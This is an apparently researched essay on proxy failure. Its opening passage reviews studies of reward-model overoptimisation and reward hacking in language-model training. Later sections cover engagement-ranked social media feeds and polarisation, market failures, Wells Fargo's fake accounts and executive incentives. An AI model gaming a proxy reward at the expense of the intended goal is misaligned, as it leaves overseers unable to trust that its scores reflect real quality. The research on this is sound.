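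Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same distance. They also noted that simple regressional noise could not explain the downturn, because with such noise the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, so some other mechanism must have caused it.

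Later researchers have found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. It adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem, but that each round helps less than the one before.

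Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much pressure a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more pressure brings no further benefit and risks doing harm. Data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 40 per cent.

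The test of the part about data used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak scores. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the square root is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish.

Their proofs also show that for any proxy that gives the best possible estimate of each answer's gold score, given all the comparisons, the expected gold score of the answer the optimiser picks equals its expected proxy score. Raising the expected proxy score therefore cannot lower the expected gold score. In the essay example, a judge who knew about the clerical slips would read a recorded mark of 150 as 50. In this setting, harm comes from taking scores at face value, and a regulator can avoid it by discounting them correctly.

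That remedy works only while the evidence continues to mean the same thing. The proofs assume that an answer's availability is independent of its quality and of the comparisons. In the first week, Hanoi's officials could have estimated perfectly how many wild rats each tail represented, but the estimate would have been wrong once people started breeding rats. This is a good reason to treat the adversarial variant separately from the other three.

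### What an institution could check

The translation agency can check several of these assumptions. Before it introduces a bonus, it can look at how translators spend their time to see whether they have any slack. It can keep measuring something valuable that the bonus does not reward, for example by counting complaints about errors, and see whether it gets worse when the bonus starts. It can also find out whether translators would do careful work on a fixed wage.

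The errors in the measure are harder to study. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that in real settings we can't observe the goal or the discrepancy, and they call for research on how common heavy tails are. This is a serious problem for a goal like "a good education" but a smaller one for accurate translation, where the agency can pay a second translator to check the work. It could check fifty jobs by its fastest translators and fifty by average ones. If the fastest did worse work overall, pushing for more speed was probably a mistake.

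Such a check would reveal common faults, but a sample of fifty would miss a fault that affects one job in a thousand about 95 per cent of the time. In the heavy-tailed cases, rare faults decide the outcome, so the agency would do better to check every job with an exceptional score.

Researchers have tested these results much less than the number of theorems might suggest. The curve that rises and then falls has the best support, but the experiments behind it mostly used another AI model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate heavy tails with a simulation rather than data from an institution. The assumption that outcomes are statistically independent makes the mathematics easier, but everyday experience counts against that assumption. The displacement of unrewarded work is easier to test outside a computer,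 and economists have done so in field trials that gave an incentive to only some workers or schools.

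## Evidence from social media ranked by engagement

Most social media companies earn their money from advertising, so they gain when people spend longer on their sites. They choose which posts each person sees largely by predicting *engagement*, meaning clicks, replies, shares, viewing time and other measurable reactions. Critics say this favours posts that make people angry, and that those posts have made politics more hostile. Researchers can test parts of this claim unusually well, because they can change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with everyone else.

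### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens an app, the ranking system gathers possible posts and estimates how likely that person is to react to each one in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The system then combines the estimates into one score:

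score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The company sets the weights, and they can reverse the order in which two posts appear. Suppose a reader has a 30 per cent chance of liking a photo of a friend's baby and a 2 per cent chance of commenting on it. The same reader has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post that insults their home town and a 10 per cent chance of commenting. If likes and comments each count for one point, the photo scores 0.32 and the insult 0.15. If every comment, angry or friendly, counts for five points instead, the photo scores 0.40 and the insult 0.55, so the insult appears first.

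In proxy-failure terms, the platform is the regulator, the people who post are the agents, and engagement is the proxy. The goal is harder to name, because users, shareholders and people worried about politics want different things from a feed.

### Facebook's change of 2018

Comments, likes and shares on Facebook fell through 2017, according to internal company documents summarised in Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by what it called "meaningful social interactions". The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave users' wellbeing as one reason, citing research that posts from brands and publishers did less for wellbeing than posts from friends and family. The new score still counted likes but gave more weight to comments, shares and other reactions, Bernoff explains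 in *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive posts were going viral and that this gave publishers a reason to make more of them. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal memos, report that he cited a BuzzFeed list mocking things that white people say. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed was struggling to find an audience for its news videos and its articles about animals.

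Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were rewriting their posts to provoke outrage, which brought in comments and reactions. Staff warned that the change was making Facebook "an angrier place", according to Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). Meanwhile, the interactions Facebook wanted had started to increase.

This is good evidence for the middle steps of proxy failure, which are the new reward and the agents' response to it, but weaker evidence that the goal suffered. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking. The researchers found that toxic and false posts were unusually common among reshares, but that doesn't show they were rarer before 2018. A comparison of the feed before and after the change would also reflect other political changes over the same period. In *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us*,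 Warzel argues that Facebook had produced bad results under the earlier ranking too, when low-quality news and entertainment kept people watching passively and left them feeling worse.

### What ranking adds to a feed

People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may reflect those choices rather than the ranking. Milli and colleagues designed an audit of Twitter (now X) to separate the two effects. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected two lists of tweets for each. One held the ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown first, and the other held the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order.

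The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological lists in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD would move a typical tweet from the 50th percentile of ratings in the chronological list to about the 68th.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
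| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 SD in each case. They left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own.

The bottom row of the table is close to a test of the strong version of Goodhart's law, if the chronological list is treated as an unoptimised feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer, so the proxy did go up. For tweets in general, the ranking gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted, so the strong version fails. It holds for political tweets, where users would have been happier with the newest ones.

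The chronological list is an imperfect baseline because people on Twitter may have already learned to write what the ranking promotes. If so, their newest tweets would be angrier too, and the audit would understate the effect. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. GPT-4, a language model, rated the tweets separately and produced broadly the same results, so the participants' political bias is unlikely to explain the pattern.

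### Whether a different feed changes people

Political scientists call lasting hostility towards political opponents *affective polarisation*. It is different from feeling worse about them just after reading a tweet, which may not last a month. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100 degrees.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment run during the 2024 American election campaign to test whether hostile posts cause affective polarisation. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds, and 1,256 completed the study. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support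 for political violence. After three days with unchanged feeds, one group spent a week with these posts pushed far down the feed, which cut their exposure by 91 per cent. Another group saw 23 per cent more of these posts than its controls did.

Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs. The margins of error are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. Anger while scrolling was about five points out of 100 lower in the first group and about five points higher in the second, but the difference in emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

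The experiment shows that hostile posts make people somewhat more hostile, but it gives less support to the idea that engagement ranking supplies those posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, and reordering the feed had no significant effect on time spent or reshares. On this evidence, a system that maximised engagement would promote political posts whether or not they were hostile, but the Twitter audit found that ranking specifically promoted hostility. The two studies may disagree because they measured hostility differently and in different years.

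*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole ranking system instead of one kind of post. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and in the summer of 2023 the researchers paid people to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed before the study. Moving these people to the ranked feed increased their engagement by 0.14 SD and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 SD. For example, 25 per cent of those who moved called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

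Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after they leave it. For people who began on the chronological feed, time on the ranked feed increased the number of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by 60 per cent. Differences in character between people who had chosen each feed could also explain part of the asymmetry.

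A move to the right is not in itself a failure, and the study can't show whether X promoted conservative posts because they were engaging or for some other reason. It also shows a problem with testing for a common root by lowering optimisation pressure. If ranking has a lasting effect on whom people follow, switching it off may change little even when ranking caused the harm.

This explanation does not extend to polarisation, however, because switching the ranking on had no detectable effect on affective polarisation either. The estimate was −0.004 SD for an index that combined affective polarisation with party loyalty.

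The largest of these field experiments looked for better rankings instead of removing ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people, some of whom served as controls, between September 2024 and February 2025. They tried five alternatives:

- moving up posts that software classed as compassionate, curious or well reasoned
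- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of both parties
- replacing them with posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value
- adding news from 95 credible sources of varied politics

Together, the five versions reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Only two had a significant effect individually. The one that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD, and the one that moved outrage down reduced it by 0.042 SD. None of the five increased people's knowledge of the news, and support for partisan violence did not change.

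These effects are small, and fewer than 4,000 people answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues also named ten main outcomes in advance. Even if nothing had any effect, at least one of ten independent tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold about 40 per cent of the time. But all five feeds moved polarisation in the same direction, and the size of the effect is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

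### The 2020 election studies

The best-known evidence against the critics comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. The study covered more than twenty thousand people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram, according to Ingram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. A second experiment removed all reshared posts for 23,000 Facebook users for three months. They saw much less political news and clicked less, but polarisation did not change, as Princeton SPIA (2023) reports. A third experiment showed people less content from sources that shared their politics, with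 the same result.

The chronological feed contained less abuse than the ranked feed on Facebook, but more politics and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. These changes could have had opposing effects.

Critics also dispute whether the study tested Facebook's normal ranked feed. After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that these changes reduced misinformation in the feed, and in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* they faulted the original article for not accounting for the changes. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of the critics, told UCD that the article had given the impression that Facebook's standard ranking was good at stopping misinformation. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though it had no right to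 approve the results before publication, according to Courthouse News. The criticism damages conclusions about misinformation. It matters less for polarisation, though if the changes made the feed less polarising, the experiment would also have had less harm to remove.

Researchers also disagree about the size of the effect. Cunningham (2023) points out that although the treatments ran for three months, people answered the surveys after about six weeks on average. All three experiments estimated effects on polarisation of less than 0.03 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.03 SD either way. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because they changed one person's feed for a few weeks while friends, relatives and politicians carried on as before. Multiplying 0.03 SD by 20 gives 0.6 SD, more than half of the roughly 1.1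 SD by which polarisation in the United States grew over 40 years. The multiplier is very rough, but his main point is sound that a finding of no measurable effect rules out only effects above a certain size. The 0.027 SD effect that Stray and colleagues later found would have been too small for the Meta studies to detect reliably, so the two sets of results are compatible.

The experiments also leave out the people who write the posts. According to the Facebook memos, the harm began when publishers and political parties changed what they produced, but changing a few thousand readers' feeds gives a publisher no reason to write differently. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* finds little support for widespread effects from "filter bubbles", in which people see only views like their own, and focuses on the incentive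 to produce divisive material. No feed experiment has tested that incentive on a whole platform.

In July 2026, the 2020 collaboration also reported that most people rarely saw posts from sources that repeatedly published falsehoods, and that removing those posts did not measurably change anyone's beliefs, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Its author, who studies misinformation, thought the research was rigorous but worried that technology companies would use it to clear themselves of blame.

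### Polarisation among people who were offline

Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation, for reasons that have little to do with the Meta experiments. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that between 1996 and 2012, American polarisation grew most in the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. In 2022 they compared a dozen countries and found that polarisation had risen in some and fallen in others, although people in all of them had taken up social media. Cunningham adds that American polarisation was rising for about 20 years before social media existed, and he estimates that social media accounts for only about a quarter of people's exposure to political news.

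This is strong evidence that something else drove the early rise. It is much weaker evidence about the years since 2012, and Cunningham knew of no later data of the same kind. People who stay offline can also pick up hostility that began online if television hosts and politicians repeat what did well there. The comparison between countries is harder to dismiss, because it shows that ranked feeds do not reliably produce polarisation, though they may still do so where parties and broadcasters are already hostile.

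### Four possible causes

A feed could be divisive because of the target its ranking optimises, the structure of the network, what users want, or the advertising business.

The ranking target has the best evidence, but the measured effects on polarisation are small. Milli and colleagues attribute 0.24 standard deviations of extra hostility to the ranking after allowing for whom people follow. Stray and colleagues tried alternative rankings, which narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees. On a similar scale, the American gap grew from about 25 to about 50 between 1978 and 2020, so the improvement is roughly 6 per cent of the rise. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because writers would adapt too, but nobody has measured this.

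In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg trace three familiar problems of social media to the network itself. They simulated a very simple platform where language models with individual personalities could post, repost and follow one another, without a system that predicted what would engage each user. The simulated users still formed echo chambers, a small elite got most of the attention, and political extremists had outsized influence.

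If this holds for people, changing what the ranking optimises for would leave much of the problem in place. But some selection remains even without a ranking algorithm, because users still decide what to repost, and posts with more reposts reach more people. The simulated users are also language models trained on human writing, so they may have copied habits that people picked up on ranked platforms. In practice, the network and the ranking are hard to separate, since Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranking changed whom people followed.

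Users' own demand explains another part. Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated. This list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, and people felt happier reading it. However, it was less hostile almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking, and readers felt no better about their opponents.

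A better measure of what users want would therefore fix the part of the problem that users dislike. It would not necessarily make politics less hostile, because many people are content to read attacks on their opponents. The study by Milli and colleagues may exaggerate this, because it chose from only twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, and probably few were civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the list contained much less hostility without narrowing people's exposure to the other side. Research on YouTube also suggests that demand plays a part, since people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, not only through recommendations.

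The advertising business would be the deeper cause if companies could make feeds less divisive only by losing money. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative feeds reduced use of Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and of Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased use of X by 19 seconds. On X, at least, it was therefore possible to improve the existing ranking so that it reduced polarisation and kept people on the platform longer. When a company misses such an improvement, the fault lies in its ranking system rather than its advertising business.

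However, users reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 SD), mainly when the feed added news or challenged their stereotypes. Some of the conflict may therefore be between what is good for politics and what people enjoy, and that part would remain on a platform without advertisements.

Other researchers more strongly suspect the business model. Anthony Paik, who worked with Bagchi on the critique of the Meta study, said that companies can reduce misinformation by changing their algorithms but may have no financial incentive to do so. Facebook's 2018 change is consistent with this, since it followed a fall in activity. But every platform in these experiments kept the same source of income, so the experiments cannot show how much of the harm comes from advertising. Measuring that would require comparing feeds run by companies that depend on advertising with feeds run by companies that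 depend on subscriptions.

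## Evidence from markets

A platform that sells people's attention to advertisers makes money whether or not those people are glad of the time they spent on it. John and colleagues think profit and welfare diverge in this way across markets in general. They write that, on the standard economic view, profit is a proxy for welfare. A company makes a profit when buyers pay more for its product than the labour and materials cost, so seeking profit should move resources to where they do the most good. In practice, prices leave out some costs and benefits. Economists call the results *market failures*, and John and colleagues count these as proxy failures.

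Economists could explain market failures long before anyone called them proxy failures. The new name adds to their explanation only if profit became a worse measure of welfare because companies pursued it harder.

### A harm that is missing from the price

Suppose a factory sells a good for €100, which is what it is worth to the buyers. Each unit costs €80 to make, and the smoke from making it does €40 of harm to the neighbours. The factory makes a profit of €20 a unit, but the factory, buyers and neighbours together lose €20.

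In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing harms like this. A tax of €40 a unit turns the factory's €20 profit into a €20 loss, so it stops making the good. If some buyers would pay €130, the factory could still make €10 a unit after tax, and those sales would be worth making despite the harm. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that a tax may be unnecessary, because the neighbours could pay the factory €30 a unit to stop, leaving both sides €10 better off. This could easily work with one neighbour, but a thousand would struggle to organise it, and Coase attributes the continuing harm to the time and expense of bargaining.

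Neither explanation needs optimisation pressure. If the factory expands from 10 units to 1,000, its profit rises from €200 to €20,000, and so does the loss to society. Profit overstates the benefit by €40 a unit at both scales. The pressure multiplied the harm without making profit a worse measure, because the price excluded the harm even for the first unit.

The answer changes if the chimney has a filter that keeps the harm down to €10 a unit, and the owner then finds that removing the filter would save €10.

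| | Cost | Profit | Harm | Result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | €80 | €20 | €10 | €10 gain |
| Without the filter | €70 | €30 | €40 | €10 loss |

This is a closed failure because profit was a fair guide until the owner looked for ways to increase it. Correcting it also requires a more careful tax. Under a flat tax of €10 on each unit, the factory would still do better without the filter, making €20 instead of €10. A tax on the smoke itself would leave it with a €10 profit if it kept the filter and a €10 loss if it didn't.

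Something similar seems to happen in car testing. In 2013 Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues published a study of about 28 million emissions tests in New York State, where private garages do the testing. Drivers want their cars to pass, while other people breathe most of the fumes. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Tests were therefore less reliable where garages faced more pressure to win customers, although one would also expect this from a race between firms.

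Pollution can fall sharply while the pressure for profit stays high, which suggests that this pressure is not its root. From 1995, the United States made large coal-fired power plants hold a tradable permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, which gave the pollution a price. By 2010, power plants were emitting about two-thirds less than in 1990, though their owners were presumably as keen on profit as ever. Cheaper low-sulphur coal and other regulations explain part of the fall.

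### Hidden quality and too few rivals

Some markets fail because sellers know more than buyers. The economist George Akerlof explained this in 1970 with used cars. Suppose half the cars on offer are good, worth €7,000 to their owners and €8,000 to a buyer, and half are bad, worth €3,000 and €4,000. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay at most €6,000, the average value to them. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers realise that only bad cars are left and pay no more than €4,000. Each unsold good car means a lost gain of €1,000.

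No measure became unreliable in this example, and the owners of the bad cars did not have to actively deceive anyone. The remedies Akerlof discussed, such as guarantees and brand names, give buyers information or protection without making sellers less eager for money.

Proxy failure does appear when buyers rely on a figure that sellers can change. Mileage is a reasonable proxy for wear, and a low reading raises the price, so some sellers wind back the odometer. The American road-safety agency NHTSA has estimated that more than 450,000 vehicles a year are sold with false readings. The used-car market therefore has both kinds of failure. Better odometers would deal with the fraud, but buyers would still know less than sellers about the engine.

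Monopoly is harder to describe as too much optimisation pressure. Suppose a single seller has a product that costs €20 to make and has to charge every buyer the same price. Four people would buy one each, for up to €100, €90, €60 and €40.

| Price | Units sold | Profit | Total gain to buyers and seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| €90 | 2 | €140 | €150 |
| €60 | 3 | €120 | €190 |
| €40 | 4 | €80 | €210 |
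| €20 | 4 | €0 | €210 |

A monopolist charges €90 because that brings in the most profit. Competitors would push the price towards €20, where profit disappears and the total gain is highest. Profit is a very bad measure of welfare here because the monopolist has no rivals.

The example also shows that "optimisation pressure" in a market can mean either how hard a company tries to raise its profit or how hard its rivals press it. A monopolist that tried less hard to raise its profit would charge less and do more good, but less pressure from rivals would only make its monopoly more secure. In Braganza's simulation of proxy-based competition, people work hardest when competition is moderate. If real companies are similar, some markets need more competition and others need less, and advice to reduce the pressure everywhere would be wrong for the markets that need more.

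### Poverty and the overfitting argument

Sohl-Dickstein blamed poverty and extreme inequality on over-optimised capitalism. If he was right, poverty should have deepened as markets spread. China began its market reforms in the late 1970s, and India and the former Soviet bloc followed around 1990.

The number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page. The world's population grew by roughly three billion in that time, so the share fell even faster, from over 40 per cent to about 10 per cent. A narrower definition of poverty does not explain the fall, because in 2025 the World Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 a day to $3.00 and updated its price data, which added 125 million people to its count for 2022.

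Progress has slowed, however. The World Bank projects that the rate will fall only slightly, from 10.4 per cent in 2024 to 10.0 per cent in 2026. In recent years, it has risen in just one region, which covers the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Several countries there have been at war, which is a more obvious explanation for the rise than capitalism.

Other measures look worse. About 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, according to the World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025). In October 2026 the United Nations Development Programme reported that the number of people who lack things like schooling, clean water and electricity had risen to 1.2 billion, the first rise since its index began in 2010. It is too early to treat this as a reversal. Population growth was a major factor, and only 13 of the index's 108 countries had new data, according to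 the Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026).

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that stronger optimisation made poverty worse than if nothing had been done, because the poverty that Sohl-Dickstein pointed to used to be much more widespread. They do not prove that markets reduced poverty, since governments also built schools and roads, and medicine improved.

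His claim about inequality is more plausible. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the richest tenth of adults owned 76 per cent of the world's wealth and the poorest half owned 2 per cent. Markets respond to what people can pay rather than what they need, as the patients with sleeping sickness found. This was also true in medieval market towns, so it is an open failure. Stronger pressure can make the failure matter more, because resources then go more consistently to those who can pay, but it doesn't create the gap between need and ability to pay.

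### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

The idea of proxy failure applies much better inside companies, where someone chooses a measure and pays people by it. A target can fail even when nobody breaks the law. In a commentary on the article by John and colleagues, Mihnea Moldoveanu imagined a saleswoman who earns 10 per cent commission on her first million dollars of sales in a quarter, 15 per cent on the second and 20 per cent on anything above that. If she sells $4 million evenly over the year, she earns $400,000. If she arranges for all the deals to close in one quarter, she earns $650,000, and the company pays $250,000 more for the same sales.

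The American bank Wells Fargo is a more serious case. It measured success by *cross-selling*, the number of products each household had with the bank, and used an internal slogan to promote a target of eight. The measure made sense at first, since a customer with a current account, a credit card and a mortgage brings in more money and is less likely to leave. Managers then set demanding sales goals and pressed branch staff to meet them.

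In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that Wells Fargo employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank's own analysis identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card accounts that customers might not have authorised. Employees sometimes moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look real. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices, and it paid $185 million in penalties. A wider review in 2017 raised the possible total to 3.5 million accounts. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations into conduct that went back to 2002.

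This case has every step of the proxy-failure mechanism. A report commissioned by the bank's independent directors in 2017 found that misconduct increased as the goals became harder to meet, and that employees blamed pressure from managers more often than they blamed the bonus scheme. After the bank abolished its product sales goals, it opened 44 per cent fewer current accounts in October 2016 than a year earlier. News of the scandal would have put off new customers anyway, which weakens the drop as evidence.

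It is less clear whether the targets did the bank more harm than good. The unauthorised deposit accounts brought in only about $2 million in fees, a tiny fraction of the penalties. But the same targets presumably led to many genuine sales, and nobody has published an estimate of what the bank would have earned without the targets. They clearly harmed customers who paid fees on accounts they never asked for or whose credit ratings suffered.

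### Investment and the share price

Wells Fargo is famous because it went badly wrong, so it can't show how common such failures are. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) studied a large sample of American companies that were not chosen for having failed. Companies often pay chief executives partly in shares and share options that *vest*, or become theirs to sell or use, only after several years. This is meant to make executives care about the company's long-term value, with the share price as the proxy. But an executive who is about to sell shares has a reason to care about the price that month.

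Executives can raise the share price by cutting investment. Research spending reduces this quarter's reported earnings, but its benefits may take years to arrive and are hard for investors to judge. Comparing executives who sell shares with those who don't would be misleading, because an executive who expects bad news may both sell shares and cut investment. Edmans and colleagues therefore looked at when shares were due to vest. Boards had mostly fixed those dates years earlier, before anyone could know the company's prospects in a particular quarter.

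The study used 26,724 quarterly observations of companies and their chief executives from 2006 to 2010. When the value of vesting shares and options was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares that quarter. Growth in spending on research, buildings and equipment was also lower by 0.2 per cent of the company's assets a year, which was 11 per cent of the average rate of investment, or $1.8 million a year for a typical company in the sample.

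The executives also seem to have told investors about the better short-term earnings. Companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in quarters when more shares vested, and chief executives' share sales were concentrated in the days just after such forecasts.

This is some of the best evidence for proxy failure in any market, because the pressure varied from quarter to quarter for reasons mostly unrelated to the company's current prospects. It shows that agents respond to the pressure, but it is less clear that the goal suffered. Edmans and colleagues acknowledge that chief executives may generally invest too much, in which case the cuts would have been good for shareholders. They found no sign of a wider drive for efficiency, since running costs did not fall relative to sales. The cuts also tended to be smaller where large shareholders had reason to watch the company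 closely. Both findings suggest short-sightedness, but neither measures what the lost projects would have earned.

Edmans (2019) says in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that even when incentives clearly cause an action, it is generally hard to show that the action reduces long-term value. The follow-up research studied share buybacks and takeovers, where later share returns give some indication of the effect on value. Companies did more of both when more of the chief executive's equity was vesting, and vesting was also associated with lower returns over the following years. That supports the more pessimistic reading. But the investment effect is modest, and it falls well short of the strong version of Goodhart's law, since a company that paid its executives no shares might invest even less wisely.

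### Products that are hard to give up

Advertising and habit-forming products both raise doubts about the usual defence of profit as a measure, which is that people buy what they value. John and colleagues point out that economists have long argued about whether advertising mainly informs buyers or changes what they want. Habit-forming products raise a stronger doubt, because if a product weakens people's control over whether they buy it again, their purchases become poor evidence that it is good for them. In another of the commentaries, Pier Luigi Sacco complained that many people regard the mass marketing of "super-addictive goods" as a legitimate response to consumers' choices.

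Economists can measure the harm in online betting. In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had prevented most states from allowing sports betting. States then legalised it at different times, so economists could compare households in states with and without legal betting. In 2024 Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio estimated that legalisation lowered average credit scores by about 0.3 per cent, with larger effects where people could bet online. Bankruptcies and debts sent to collection agencies also rose. The average drop in credit scores is small, but most people in these states do not bet, so the effect on those who do must be larger.

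Scott Baker and colleagues, also in 2024, studied records of households' transactions and found that the money for betting came largely from savings and investments, not from other gambling or spending. Households that were already short of money built up more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often. Not all of this is harm, since someone who enjoys a bet they can afford would show up in this data only as having saved less. It is harder to argue that the betting was worth the debts and overdrafts.

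A committee of the British House of Lords reported in 2020 that 60 per cent of the gambling industry's profits came from the 5 per cent of people who had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. If this is even roughly right, the industry profits most from the customers who benefit least, and a company that looked for more customers like its most profitable ones would find more problem gamblers.

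Researchers have also estimated how much people use a product against their own wishes. In an experiment published in 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some American smartphone users to use social media less for a few weeks. These people went on using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Others could set limits on their own future screen time, and many did. From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The exact figure depends on their economic model, but the limits are direct evidence that people wanted to use their phones less than they did.

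None of these studies shows that companies widened the gap by optimising harder. The betting studies compare places with and without legal betting, but testing this claim would require comparing apps that companies have refined for years with cruder ones. Refinement plausibly matters, because a company can try two versions of an app on thousands of users and keep the one that brings in more bets, although people ruined themselves at cards long before anyone ran such tests.

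Competition may add to the problem. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued that if one company passes up a chance to exploit a human weakness, another will take it. This can't be the whole explanation, because many state lotteries have no legal competitors and still advertise scratch cards. Regulation can also work while companies continue to pursue profit. John and colleagues note that medicines have become far safer since people sold arsenic as a cure-all, even though drug companies have repeatedly found ways round the rules.

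### How far bankruptcy protects a measure

The main defence of markets is the proxy cascade, in which the threat of bankruptcy makes companies correct bad internal measures. There is some evidence for it. In a 2007 study of management in 732 manufacturing companies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen found that badly managed companies were more common where competition was weak. Moldoveanu's example of the saleswoman shows why competition could help. Her scheme costs the company 6 per cent of the revenue she brings in, so a rival that paid a flat commission could undercut it.

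The defence depends on the mistake being expensive for the company. Wells Fargo made a profit of nearly $23 billion in 2015, so the false accounts did not come close to threatening it, and the practices continued for about fourteen years. A newspaper, the *Los Angeles Times*, brought them to wide attention in 2013. Investors were badly placed to notice because they relied on the same proxy, the bank's cross-selling figures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the bank promoted these figures to investors from 2012 to 2016 even though unused and unauthorised accounts had inflated them.

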